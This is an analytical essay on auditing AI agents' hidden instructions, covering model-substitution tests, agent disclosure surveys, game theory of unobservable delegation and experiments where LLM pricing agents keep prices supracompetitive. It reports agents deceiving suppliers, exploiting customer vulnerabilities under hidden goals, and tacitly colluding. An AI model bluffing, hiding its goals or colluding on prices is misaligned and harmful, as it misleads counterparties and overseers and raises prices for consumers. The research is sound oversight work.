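A tester who can query the agent at will can have 150 dealings with it in an afternoon instead of waiting three years. She can also ask questions whose answers she already knows, such as whether the shop has a kettle in stock just after she has bought the last one. She would learn how often the agent misstates facts about stock, but she still wouldn't learn the ceiling.

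An outsider could ask the agent whether it has been instructed to bluff, but its answer depends on those same instructions. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) tested the simpler question of whether models admit to being AI when asked, and found that the system prompt made a large difference. Adding an explicit instruction to disclose worked better on some companies' models than on others.

Researchers have made more progress on testing whether a service runs the model it advertises. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) compares a sample of the service's answers with a sample from a reference copy of the model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that a provider could defeat this test by sending only some requests to another model, and that different serving software could produce false results. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) uses prompts that look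 like ordinary traffic, so a dishonest provider can't recognise the test and route it to the advertised model.

The newest method comes from Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*. The tester runs her own copy of the advertised model and measures how surprising each of the service's answers is to it:

z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²)

For each token t, s is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to that token, H is the expected value of s, and σ² is its variance. An answer's z should be near zero if it came from the advertised model, and will often be high if it came from another. Honest services use different temperatures, so the tester first finds the temperature at which the whole batch of answers looks most typical. She then counts the answers whose z is still above 3, and flags the service if the count exceeds a threshold of five to eight in 200, depending on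 the model and the type of request.

A test of 200 requests cost less than 16 cents in fees. On 26 honest services, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 7%. When a dishonest service sent 10% of requests to another model, the test caught it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 cases. It did worst when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, and in one such case it caught the substitution no more than 7% of the time, even when a quarter of the answers came from the older release. The two earlier tests that Mei and colleagues adapted for comparison caught nothing at 10% substitution once they had to allow for honest differences in settings.

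This is useful to the shop, which pays a developer for a particular model and can check that it gets it. It is of little use to the kettle supplier, because the tester needs the weights of the advertised model, and most agents run on models whose weights are secret. Instructions can also cause false alarms. One honest service that openly added its own system prompt set off the alarm in 79% of tests with short answers and 99% with long ones. The shop's agent always has a system prompt, so it could well set off the alarm too, and the alarm wouldn't show what the prompt contained. Even a perfect test of model identity couldn't distinguish between two shops that gave the same model opposite orders.

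### What agent makers publish

Outsiders could skip some of this work if companies published more about their agents. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, looked for 45 kinds of public information on each of 30 widely used agents, as of the end of 2025. They found nothing for 227 of the 1,350 entries, or 17%. The gaps were largest for safety, testing and social impact, where an outsider would most want information. Of the 240 entries on these topics, 135 were empty.

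For 21 of the 30 agents, Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of telling people by default that they are dealing with an AI. For 23, they found no information about third-party testing. Six agents used settings that make their web traffic look like a person's, while one, ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests so that a website could confirm where they came from. The researchers did not test the agents, and some companies may do things they don't document. The researchers gave every company four weeks to correct the entries on its agents, but received substantive comments on only four agents.

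Platforms on which businesses build their own agents had the least safety information, with 66% of their safety entries empty. The kitchenware shop would probably use one of these platforms, which generally leave it to the business to tell customers about the AI. Even a complete entry would describe the product as the developer sells it, so a survey of developers would not find the $22 ceiling or the order to keep it secret, both of which the shop added itself.

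### Testing the conduct itself

However, outsiders may not need to know the agent's instructions. A regulator can test whether a shop's agent lies to suppliers and, if it does, fine the shop whatever the owner intended. The same approach could work for prices, using regret-based tests of whether an agent could have earned more by pricing differently.

Jiang and colleagues provide the best evidence for this view. Besides looking for hidden goals, they trained detectors to recognise replies that exploited something the customer had disclosed, such as being short of money, to push one option. Instructing the model to hide its goal made it very hard to attribute the push to the operator, but these detectors still scored about 90%. A consumer regulator that only has to prove the exploitation would be in a fairly strong position.

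A test covers only the situations the tester tried. Jiang and colleagues trained detectors on three kinds of customer vulnerability and tested them on a fourth. These detectors scored 73%, compared with 84% for detectors trained on the same number of examples spread over all four kinds. The limit that Bellot and colleagues prove also applies here, because an agent that passes every test in normal trading may behave differently in a shortage.

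A test also covers only the version tested. With a stated goal, GPT-4.1-mini pushed the operator's option in 67% of replies, the later GPT-5.4-mini in 31% and GPT-6.1-sol in about 2% or less. A regulator that judged one of these models by testing another would have been badly wrong. The shop can change the agent's behaviour even more quickly by editing its instructions. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, point out that pre-release tests don't account for what deployers add later, and that two agents built on the same system can behave differently because of their prompts. A regulator can test again, and probably should do so without warning, but it would find out about a change in the instructions only after the agent's behaviour had changed enough to show up in the results.

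## What game theory says about instructions the other side cannot see

The shop can rewrite its agent's instructions overnight without the supplier or the regulator noticing. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, shows that this advantage has a drawback, because the shop can't use an instruction to influence the supplier's offer if the supplier can't see it.

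### Sending someone tougher than yourself

Suppose a shop and its supplier would gain $100 in total from a kettle deal, and the supplier makes one final offer of how to split it. If the shop's owner bargains in person, she will take $1, since the alternative is nothing, and the supplier knows this and offers $1. If she instead sends an agent that refuses anything below $60, and the supplier knows that, the supplier has to offer $60 or lose the deal.

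In what economists call strategic delegation, a player gains by sending an agent bound to act in a way the player would not. In *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, Kalai, Kalai and colleagues trace the idea to Thomas Schelling's work in the 1950s and describe an agent with irreversible instructions as a device that commits the player to a strategy.

*Observable Contracts* (Fershtman, Judd and Kalai, 1990) proves that when players can hire agents, and everyone knows the contracts and knows that everyone else does, any Pareto optimal outcome can become the only subgame perfect equilibrium. An outcome is Pareto optimal if nobody can improve on it without making someone else worse off. In a subgame perfect equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own strategy, and no player relies on a threat they wouldn't carry out when the time came. For two competing firms, the possible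 outcomes in *Observable and Renegotiable Contracts as Commitments to Cooperate* include the one with the highest joint profit, so published pricing rules could help rivals collude.

The owner must also be unable to change her mind. *Commitments with Third Parties* finds that even visible, irrevocable contracts help only if the principal can stop talking to her agent or can keep the agent away from the opponent. If all three can go on bargaining, the principal never does better with an agent than alone. This is a problem for using AI agents, because their instructions are easy to edit. A supplier who reads "refuse anything below $60" can reply that the owner should change the number.

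### The same demand, hidden

The agent accepts any offer of at least t and refuses anything lower. If the supplier sees t before making its offer, it pays t, so the shop can ask for nearly all of the $100.

If t is hidden, any value from $0 to $100 can be part of a Nash equilibrium. Suppose the shop sets its minimum, t, at $50, and the supplier correctly expects this and offers $50. The supplier would lose the deal by offering less, and the shop would gain nothing by changing t. The same reasoning works for $10 or $90.

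But most of these equilibria are fragile. Once an offer has arrived, accepting it is never worse than refusing it, so an agent that accepts everything does at least as well as one with a minimum. It does better if the supplier sometimes offers too little by mistake. Suppose the supplier normally offers $50 but offers $25 in one deal out of 20. An agent with a $50 minimum earns $47.50 on average, and one with a $25 minimum earns $48.75. The shop will therefore lower its agent's minimum, and a supplier who expects this will offer less.

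Even a modest chance of being seen changes the result. Suppose the supplier sees t with probability q, and the shop can't tell in advance whether it will. By setting t at $100, the shop gets $100 whenever the supplier sees it and nothing otherwise, or 100q on average. (If a supplier left with nothing might walk away, read $100 as $99.99.) The shop can secure this amount whatever the supplier expects, so no equilibrium that pays the shop less can survive:

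| Chance q that the supplier sees t | What the shop earns by demanding $100 | Equilibrium payoffs that survive |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $0 to $100 |
| 0.1 | $10 | $10 to $100 |
| 0.6 | $60 | $60 to $100 |
| 1 | $100 | $100 |

The shop also has a reason to keep a high minimum if the supplier might see it. If q is 0.1 and suppliers who don't see the minimum make mistakes at the same rate as before, a $50 minimum earns $47.75 on average and a $25 minimum earns $46.38, because a supplier who sees the $25 minimum pays only $25. In this example, the $50 minimum earns more as long as q is above about 5%.

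The supplier must see t *before* it makes its offer. If a court two years later orders the shop to produce its instructions, that may expose a lie, but it doesn't raise q.

Seeing the instruction reliably one time in ten is also different from always seeing it with slight noise. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, studied the second case and found that even slight noise eliminates the advantage of moving first. If the supplier always receives a report of t that is right 99% of the time, but is already certain that the shop chose a low t, it will treat a report of a high t as an error. The shop then can't change the supplier's mind by changing t.

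Bagwell's result depends on each player choosing one definite strategy. *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (van Damme and Hurkens, 1997) allowed players to randomise and found that Bagwell's game always has another equilibrium, which is close to the one with perfect observation when the noise is small. *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) reached a similar conclusion for more players, except where payoffs are tied in special ways. But people may not find that equilibrium. *Does Noise Undermine the First-Mover Advantage?* (Schlag and Oechssler, 2000) modelled players who learn or evolve, who often ended up at outcomes where the first mover has no advantage. *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, however, tested four versions of a similar game in a laboratory and found no support for Bagwell's prediction among experienced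 players. A slightly blurred view of the shop's instructions is probably still worth something, but the theory gives stronger support for an occasional clear view.

### When hidden contracts still matter

The best-known negative result on hidden contracts is in Katz's *Game-Playing Agents* (1991), which shows that they do not change a game's Nash equilibrium outcomes if everyone knows that some contract solves the ordinary problems between principal and agent, and if the two have the same preferences over income and effort. The $100 example fits this result. Any split can be a Nash equilibrium with a hidden agent, but the same is true without one, because the owner might threaten to refuse less than $60 and the supplier might believe her.

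Katz adds that these assumptions typically fail. Terms that a principal writes only to motivate an agent, or to share risk with it, may then commit her as a side effect. An AI model's training might work similarly. If suppliers know that a model never goes back on a final offer, a shop that uses it can make credible final offers without showing suppliers its prompt.

Koçkesen and Ok (2002), in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, point out two other gaps in Katz's result. The other side may be able to see whether a player has hired an agent, even if it can't see the contract. And when players move in sequence, some Nash equilibria depend on empty threats, so hidden delegation might change which outcomes are credible even if it doesn't change the set of Nash outcomes.

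In their example, a proposer can make a low offer, which gives $5 to the proposer and $1 to the responder, or a high offer, which reverses the amounts. A responder who plays in person accepts either, so the proposer makes the low offer. The responder can instead pay an agent under one of two hidden contracts. The tough contract pays the agent for refusing a low offer or accepting a high one, and the weak contract pays for accepting anything. A low offer earns the proposer $5 from a weak agent and nothing from a tough one, while a high offer earns $1 from either. A proposer facing an agent will therefore make the low offer only if they think there is at least a one in five chance that the contract is weak.

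Koçkesen and Ok argue that the proposer shouldn't believe this. Nobody would pay for an agent who accepts exactly what they would accept themselves, so hiring one suggests that the contract is tough. Koçkesen and Ok use this reasoning to restrict what players may believe after an unexpected move. They then prove a general result for finite two-player games in which both players can see every earlier move. Suppose the original game has a Nash equilibrium that is better for the delegating player than the subgame perfect outcome, and in which the other side acts rationally at every step. Then, if agents are cheap enough, the delegating player always hires one and gains by it. The theorem assumes that only one side can delegate, that the hiring is visible, that the agent is as well informed as the principal, and that the principal and agent can't renegotiate once play has begun.

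Koçkesen and Ok cite mixed experimental evidence on whether people reason like this. They also note that in their example the equilibrium with a tough agent fails a standard test, which repeatedly removes strategies that are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. The equilibrium passes if there is any chance that the other side sees the contract.

The inference looks much weaker for AI agents. It works for human agents because hiring someone costs money and takes thought, so whoever did it must have had a reason. A shop uses an AI agent because it is cheap and works at night, and would do so even if the shop gained nothing in bargaining. A supplier talking to one therefore learns almost nothing about how tough the agent's instructions are.

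If both sides can sign hidden contracts, even more outcomes are possible. *Unobservable contracts as precommitments* finds that any Nash equilibrium outcome can then be sustained in a sequential game if each player gets more than they could guarantee themselves. Hidden agents could therefore help two parties cooperate or help one exploit the other, but the theory allows so many outcomes that it predicts very little.

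### Incentives and instructions

The tough contract in Koçkesen and Ok's example gives the agent an incentive to turn down the low offer. The agent earns more by refusing, even though its principal would rather have the $1. They contrast this with instructive delegation, in which the principal gives the agent a strategy to follow. The other side can believe an instructed agent's threat only to the extent that it expects the agent to obey.

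Fershtman and Kalai (1997) introduced the distinction in *Unobserved Delegation*, which describes situations where delegation helps a player even though nobody else can observe it and the players could have played the game themselves. How much it can help depends on the kind of delegation, whether the game may be repeated, and the probability that the other side observes it.

The $22 ceiling in the shop's prompt is an instruction. "Get the lowest price you can" is closer to an incentive, because the agent has to decide for itself when to refuse, although nobody pays it to do so. Most real prompts probably mix the two.

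AI makes detailed instructions more practical than they were with people. Koçkesen and Ok let contracts depend only on the outcome of the game, partly because it is unclear how a principal could observe an agent's strategy when that strategy involves chance. The shop's owner can come close to observing her agent's strategy by re-running the agent and counting the refusals, but the supplier sees only one refusal.

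### What secrecy costs the deployer

Suppose the bank has cut the shop's credit, so the shop really can't pay more than $18 a kettle this month. Its agent says so, but a bluffing agent would say the same thing, so the supplier holds out for $20 and both lose a deal they wanted. The agent may also promise to buy another 400 kettles in December in return for a lower price today, but the supplier can't see whether anyone has authorised that order.

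The owner also can't solve this by saying that someone else controls the decision. *Lying about Delegation (2015)* describes a bargaining experiment in which proposers could let a third party decide, but responders could not check whether they had. A significant number of proposers made the decision themselves and claimed to have delegated it. An owner can just as easily say that her AI sets the limit and she can't change it, whether or not that is true.

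A shop with nothing to hide therefore has a reason to show its instructions, or at least the parts it wants believed. But a buyer can also gain by keeping some things uncertain. *Equilibrium opacity in ultimatum‐offer bargaining* (Konrad and Thum, 2020) models a buyer who sends a delegate whose willingness to pay is random, either above or below the buyer's own by the same amount.

Hidden instructions could help the shop. Suppose a kettle costs the supplier $14 and the supplier names one final price. If it knows that the shop will pay up to $22, it asks $22. If it knows only that the agent's ceiling is equally likely to be $20 or $24, it can ask $20 and make $6 for certain, or ask $24 and make $10 half the time, an average of $5. It asks $20, the sale always goes through, and the shop saves $2 a kettle. Konrad and Thum find many equilibria of this kind, in which opacity helps the buyer without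 reducing the chance of a deal. *Opacity in bargaining over public good provision* (Lamprecht and Thum, 2023) applies the idea to a shared good such as a park. The responder again gains and the parties always reach agreement, but they provide too little of the good.

In the kettle example, the supplier has a reason to drop its price only if it knows that the shop draws the ceiling from $20 and $24. So the shop does best here by revealing how it sets the ceiling and hiding only the result of the draw.

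### Programs that read each other

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) analyzes games in which both sides submit programs that can read each other, so neither side's instructions are hidden. Suppose the supplier can send good kettles or faulty ones, and the shop can pay in full or find an excuse not to. If both behave well, each gains $3. If only one cheats, it gains $5 and the other gains nothing. If both cheat, each gains $1. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by cheating in a single deal, whatever the other does.

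Now suppose each side submits a program to act for it, and each program can read the other's text. Both sides submit the same program, which cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and cheats otherwise. The texts match, so both programs cooperate and each side gains $3. If one side submits a different program, the other side's program cheats, and the side that switched gets at most $1. Neither side gains by switching, so this is an equilibrium, and it doesn't require a court or a second deal.

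Tennenholtz proves that programs can reach any feasible outcome that gives each player at least the payoff the others cannot stop that player from getting. He assumes that everyone writes in an agreed language, that every program stops and produces an answer, and that a computer runs exactly the programs the players submitted. A player who submits an invalid program suffers a large loss.

Comparing texts is a brittle way to recognise a cooperative opponent. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that two programs using this test defect against each other if one is written in C++ and the other in Python. Agents that compare prompts would also defect if their prompts differed by a comma. One remedy is a program that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate, but proving anything about a large neural network may be impossible.

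A program can also find out what its opponent does by running it. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes an earlier design by Oesterheld that cooperates with a small probability, say 5%, whatever the opponent does. Otherwise it simulates the opponent and cooperates only if the simulated opponent does. When two of these programs meet, each simulation may start another, but the 5% rule ends the chain after about 20 steps on average. With three players, each program has two opponents to simulate, so each simulation would start 1.9 new ones on average and the process might never end. Cooper and colleagues fix this by giving all the programs the same random numbers. They prove that without shared random numbers, simulation can't reach every outcome that Tennenholtz's programs can.

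They suggest that the programs could be prompts for language models. Language models could also read the programs. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses them as approximate interpreters of an opponent's program. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) showed models the code for 239 repeated prisoner's dilemma strategies and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the strategies' names were hidden, and 84% when every name in the code was replaced by a random string. Newer models would probably do better. All the models were worse at judging programs that use chance, which matters because most AI agents use chance.

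Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had models write programs to play against each other, and told some of the models to deceive their opponents where it would help. The deceivers did not do much better than their opponents. But these programs were short pieces of Python, whereas the shop's agent consists of a prompt and billions of weights. Reading the prompt alone may not be enough to predict what the agent will do.

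If the supplier could run the shop's agent, it could also find the agent's price ceiling. There are 800 one-cent steps between $14 and $22, and the supplier would need only ten test offers if each one halved the range. A shop that allowed this would choose the ceiling it wanted the supplier to find, perhaps $15. The supplier could then send an agent that refuses anything below $21, and there would be no deal.

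Fortunately, cooperation doesn't require full visibility. Wärneryd (2014), in *Observable Strategies, Commitments, and Contracts*, proves that full visibility is logically impossible if players may respond to each other's strategies in every conceivable way. Given any list of strategies, one can define a new strategy that responds to each listed strategy differently from how that strategy responds to itself. The new strategy differs from every strategy on the list, so no list can be complete.

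Wärneryd then shows that players can sometimes cooperate when they see only which broad class the opponent's strategy belongs to. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player sees only whether the other plans to cooperate with members of the cooperative class, and mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. For the supplier, a reliable answer to "will this agent pay in full if the kettles are good?" might be more useful than the whole prompt.

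### When reputation can replace observation

Reputation is one reason suppliers could trust human buyers whose private instructions they never saw. Game theory supports this up to a point. Kalai and colleagues cite the folk theorem of repeated games, under which patient players who meet repeatedly can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what they could guarantee themselves. Tennenholtz gets roughly the same range of outcomes from a single meeting when the players' programs are visible.

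The shop gained $1,600 from the false statement in the email. Suppose it deals with the supplier weekly, and the relationship is worth $50 a week more than buying elsewhere. If the shop values money a week later at 0.2% less, or about 10% less over a year, all the future weeks are worth:

50 × 0.998 / 0.002 = $24,950

If the supplier would end the relationship after catching a lie, the shop should tell the truth whenever the chance of being caught is above 1,600 / 24,950, or 6.4%. A lie about stock or delivery dates could easily carry a higher risk than that. But the supplier may never learn the shop's ceiling, and if there is no chance of being caught lying about it, no amount of future business will keep the shop honest.

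Toughness is easier to establish than honesty, because the supplier can see a refusal. If the agent turns down $19 every week for a year, the supplier will come to believe that the agent refuses $19, whatever is in the prompt.

Being able to replace an agent weakens reputation in another way. If the shop could return under a new name and win back its position in ten weeks, being caught would cost it only about $500, and even certain detection wouldn't deter a $1,600 lie. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, study agents that can do this, such as those on blockchains where anyone can create an identity. In their model, a good and well-established record brings an agent more business, which gives it more to lose but also more to steal. Leaving aside future business and the cost of good service, cheating pays better than honest work when:

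[θ − f − κ(1 − a)] v > R

Here v is the value that customers entrust to the agent, θ is the share of v it can steal, and f is its normal fee. κ is the share of v that it must deposit and would forfeit for cheating, a is the cost of tying up each dollar of deposit, and R is the cost of starting again. Suppose an agent handles $10,000, could steal half, charges 5% and could restart for $500. With no deposit, cheating brings in $4,500 more than honest work, far more than the cost of restarting. If a is 2%, a deposit of about 41% of the value is enough to make cheating no more profitable than honest work. If customers come to trust the agent with $20,000, the deposit has to rise to about 43%. A smaller deposit can be enough when the agent expects future business, but only if rebuilding a reputation is slow or expensive. Deposits also make honest work less profitable, because the agent bears the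 cost of tying up the money.

Copying an agent can help outsiders as well as hurt them. *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning to Succeed* (2025) notes that copies of one agent can work many jobs at once, and that more jobs produce more reviews. If 100 copies follow the same instructions, suppliers who pool their records could collect the 150 dealings they need in days instead of years. But the suppliers can't see whether the instructions are the same. A shop could run all its copies under one name, but tell those that handle small orders to be scrupulously honest and let the one that handles large orders bluff.

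Changing an agent's instructions overnight does the most damage to reputations based on character. A supplier trusts a human buyer of ten years partly because people's habits change slowly. Ten years of honest emails from an AI agent show how it behaved under its past instructions, but the shop may have replaced those this morning. The folk theorem doesn't depend on character, though. It requires only that the deployer will lose future business if it cheats, which remains true however often the shop edits the prompt. The supplier should therefore keep its record under the name of the shop, which has a lease and a bank account, rather than the agent's.

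## Detecting collusion between pricing agents

Suppose the shop's agent and the rival's agent have both charged $40 for a kettle since spring. The competition authority can see every price, and it suspects the shops would charge about $36 if they were really competing. It still can't tell whether anyone has broken the law, because American antitrust law generally lets firms charge similarly high prices as long as they haven't agreed to.

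### Agreement and parallel pricing

American price-fixing cases mostly rely on Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) describes how courts have read it. Rulings in 1939 and 1946 found illegal collusion between firms that had made no explicit agreement. Later courts have required one, though this reading is controversial. In 1993 the Supreme Court described tacit collusion, in which a few firms keep prices high because each recognises their shared interest, as "not in itself unlawful".

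One reason is that tacit collusion looks much like ordinary independent behaviour. If the shop leaves its price at $40 because it expects the rival to match any cut, it is acting as a sensible owner might independently. Courts would also struggle to fix the problem. Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge, thought parallel pricing undesirable, but asked in 1988 how anyone could order a firm to set prices "without regard to the likely reactions of its competitors".

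A court may infer an agreement from circumstantial evidence, but it wants parallel prices plus something that tends to exclude independent action. For the kettle shops, the evidence might look like this:

| What the authority finds | What it supports |
|---|---|
| Both shops charge $40 and follow each other's price changes | Parallel pricing, lawful by itself |
| The shop's instructions tell its agent to match the rival's increases | Still parallel pricing, since a shop can adopt this policy alone |
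| Both owners gave their agents that instruction the day after they met | Circumstantial evidence of an agreement |
| The owners wrote to each other that they would hold at $40 | Direct evidence of an agreement |

A shop's instructions to its pricing agent may help a competition authority less than it hopes. An instruction to keep to a price agreed with a rival would be strong evidence of collusion, but almost any shop would tell its agent to maximise profit, whether or not it was colluding.

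If the authority proves that competitors agreed on prices, courts apply the per se rule and condemn the agreement without examining its effects. They judge most other arrangements under the rule of reason, by examining their purpose, their effects and the market.

### Rivals that share software

The best-known American cases on algorithmic pricing concern competitors that buy software from the same company. Lawyers describe the arrangement as a wheel, with the software company as the hub, its contract with each customer as a spoke, and an agreement among the customers as the rim. In *Old Crime, New Code*, a speech from May 2026, Daniel Glad, who then led criminal antitrust enforcement at the US Justice Department, called the rim decisive in these cases. If it exists, the competitors have conspired and the per se rule applies. Otherwise, the supplier only has a set of contracts with its customers,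 which courts judge under the rule of reason.

In December 2024, in *Duffy v. Yardi Systems*, a federal court in Seattle refused to dismiss a claim that landlords had fixed rents through Yardi's software. It held that the per se rule, which makes price fixing illegal without proof that it harmed competition, could apply. Earlier that year, courts in Nevada and New Jersey had dismissed claims about hotel pricing software in *Gibson v. Cendyn Group* and *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment*, mainly because the plaintiffs had not alleged an agreement among the hotels themselves. An appeals court upheld the *Gibson* ruling in 2025.

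All three courts were deciding whether unproven allegations were enough for each case to go ahead. This stage is hard on outsiders because a plaintiff usually has to describe a plausible agreement before it can demand the documents that would show whether there was one.

Glad expects the same question to come up with language models. If two competitors feed private data about prices or capacity into one model, and each understands that its data will shape the other's recommendations, he thinks that could amount to an agreement even if the two never speak. He adds that most AI providers train on users' inputs by default, so a general-purpose model could become a hub if its users know this.

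Glad says that intent "travels with the human decision to contribute to and rely on the ...". It depends on what a person knew and what they did with that knowledge, whoever or whatever wrote the pricing rule. Prosecutors have to prove that the conduct was intentional, but not that the person knew it was a crime. Glad said he was not announcing a theory for bringing charges.

On this view, the shop's owner can't blame the software if she knows that her agent and the rival's both draw on the same confidential data and she keeps using her agent. But her intent to rely on an agent doesn't prove that she agreed to anything. If the agent only reads the rival's website, it is hard to say whom she has agreed with.

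Some states have changed the test. California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, prohibits using a "common pricing algorithm" as part of a conspiracy. The term means a method that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data to influence prices. The bill also prohibits coercing others to adopt the algorithm's recommended prices, even without an agreement among competitors. It makes every kind of claim under the state's main antitrust statute easier to start, because a complaint must still make a conspiracy plausible but need not contain facts that tend to exclude independent action.

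New York's law on rent-setting software, in force since December 2025, goes further but covers only rental housing. A landlord breaks it by knowingly or recklessly following the rent recommendations of software that pools data from several landlords. Enforcers can therefore focus on what data went into the software, which is easier to prove than what the landlords intended.

Neither law clearly covers two kettle shops that run separate agents and watch each other's posted prices. If both agents ran on the same commercial model, someone might call that model a common pricing algorithm under California's law, but would still have to show conspiracy or coercion.

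### Two agents and two instruction texts

Agents can reach high prices without an agreement between competitors, shared data or messages. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) showed this in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, using two firms that sold similar products over 300 periods. This account follows the August 2026 version of the paper.

Each firm had its own GPT-4 agent, which set a price in every period. The agent saw its own sales and profits and both firms' prices for the last 100 periods. It also wrote its plans and insights to two files to read in the next period, since the model had no other memory. The researchers didn't tell the agents how demand worked or that the rival was a computer, and the agents could communicate only through their prices. The researchers ran this market 21 times with each of two sets of instructions in December 2023 and January 2024,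 so the main results are for a model that is now very old.

Firm 1's sales in each period were:

q₁ = 100 × exp((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [exp((2 − p₁)/0.25) + exp((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1]

p₁ and p₂ are the two prices, and the 1 stands for customers who buy nothing. Each unit cost $1 to make. The researchers also varied the size of the currency unit, but all prices here are on the $1 scale. If each firm maximises its profit for a single period, each charges $1.47 and earns $22.29. A monopolist controlling both products would charge $1.92 and earn $33.75 on each. Any price above $1.47 is supracompetitive.

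Both texts told the agent to put long-run profit first and to explore many pricing strategies. The "profit text" repeated the profit goal and added that "you should not take actions which undermine profitability". The "undercutting text" allowed risky or aggressive experiments and said that pricing below a competitor usually leads to more sales.

Over the last 50 periods, both texts led to prices and profits above competitive levels. With the undercutting text, prices averaged $1.69 and profits $28.62 per firm, roughly halfway between competition and monopoly. With the profit text, prices were substantially higher, in some runs above the monopoly price, and profits came close to the monopoly level. A lack of knowledge about undercutting doesn't explain the difference, because agents with the profit text answered yes all 20 times they were asked whether undercutting a competitor typically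 increases sales.

Fish and colleagues also ran a test in which each of the two firms used a different text. Both firms still charged supracompetitive prices, but the firm with the undercutting text earned more than its rival. A shop that expects its rival to use the other text might therefore do better with the undercutting one.

In February 2026 they repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, again in 21 runs but with only the profit text. Prices averaged $1.79, with a median of $1.72, and profits averaged $27.19. After two years of progress in AI, the agents still tended to charge high prices. Because the new runs used only one text, they can't show whether the choice of text still mattered.

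Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, tried the profit and undercutting texts on another model, DeepSeek-V3.1. In the 14 baseline runs, the profit text led to an average price of $1.73 and the undercutting text to $1.40, which is below the competitive price. So an official who read the undercutting text would need to know which model received it before she could guess whether prices would be high. A warning that someone was monitoring the market lowered the profit text's average to $1.58, but prices stayed above the competitive level in six of the seven runs.

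Jain and Kiran (2025), in *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?*, propose that firms disclose their pricing prompts. But the profit text reads like ordinary business advice, and few officials would identify it as the more harmful of the two. Their proposal that firms test different prompt wordings in a simulated market before deploying an agent looks more useful. It needn't be expensive, since Garra's whole project cost about $100 in model fees.

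### Resetting a run to find the cause

An authority with only the price series can look for signs of retaliation. Fish and colleagues did this with a regression that estimates how an agent's price depends on both firms' prices in the previous period. With the profit text, the agent's price was about 1 cent lower on average if its rival's previous price had been 10 cents lower. With the undercutting text, the difference was about 0.2 cents. The agent's own price was also more persistent with the profit text. This pattern is consistent with a strategy of punishing price cuts and rewarding increases, but also with an agent that imitates its rival a little.

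To find out more, the researchers turned to the agents' written plans, which contained 88,419 sentences. Only 239 mentioned a price war. Of these, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one, and about 60% of that group came from agents with the profit text. This was only a correlation, and an agent's stated reasons may not be its real ones. The researchers therefore tested whether the sentences changed what the agents did:

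1. They chose three sentences about avoiding price wars from the agents' own plans.
2. They reset a finished run to just before one of its early periods, from the 2nd to the 13th.
3. They replaced one agent's plans with one of the sentences and erased its insights, which might have contradicted it.
4. They let the agent set its price again and compared this with the price it had originally set.

They did this for all 42 runs, both agents, 12 periods and three sentences, which produced 3,024 new prices. On average the agents charged 3.9 cents more. The increase was 5.8 cents with the undercutting text and 2.0 cents with the profit text, perhaps because agents with the profit text were already trying to avoid price wars.

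When the researchers erased the insights and implanted sentences about undercutting in the same way, prices fell by 3.8 cents. This opposite result makes it fairly clear that the implanted sentences affected prices, not just the erasure. But even with the undercutting text, prices were 22 cents above the competitive price. The effect of the sentences is small by comparison, so fear of price wars explains only part of the result, at least as far as a single period can show.

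An outsider could not have done any of this with the price series alone, because it requires the agent's stored plans, the history the agent received, and access to the model. The shop has all of these for its own agent and could easily run the same test.

However, the shop would have trouble repeating the rest of the experiment. Fish and colleagues controlled both agents, so they could watch a whole market develop under each text. The shop can re-run only its own agent and is also an outsider to its rival's. An authority that obtained both agents could learn more than either shop.

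Asking a pricing agent whether it will collude is no substitute for monitoring it. In October 2024, Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether using it to help set prices would lead a seller to collude, and it answered no. An owner could accept that answer in good faith and still end up with an agent that keeps prices high.

### What instructions and reasoning leave out

An owner who can read everything her agent reads and writes may still be unable to tell whether it is colluding. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) gave essentially the same short instructions to the cheapest models of four companies and put them in four-firm markets. When all four firms used the same model, Claude agents captured 79% of the extra profit a monopoly would bring, Gemini agents 72% and DeepSeek agents 24%. GPT agents captured none, but only because their prices drifted so high that customers stopped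 buying.

Whether agents keep prices high also depends on what information they receive and how they set prices. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied firms selling identical products, where competition should push prices down almost to cost. Agents that read the full history of both firms' prices and set one price each period could keep prices high. Agents that read a summary of their own profits and periodically set probabilities for different prices moved toward the competitive level when they faced each other. Bichler and colleagues conclude that an auditor has to examine more than the prompt and the model.

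A human may not have written the instructions either. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (Tian, 2026), one model repeatedly rewrote the instructions that two pricing agents shared, after reading the records of their markets. Total profits hardly changed, but pricing became steadier and each agent's profit moved closer to the monopoly level. On Glad's view, intent would presumably lie with whoever decided to use the rewriting model and kept its results.

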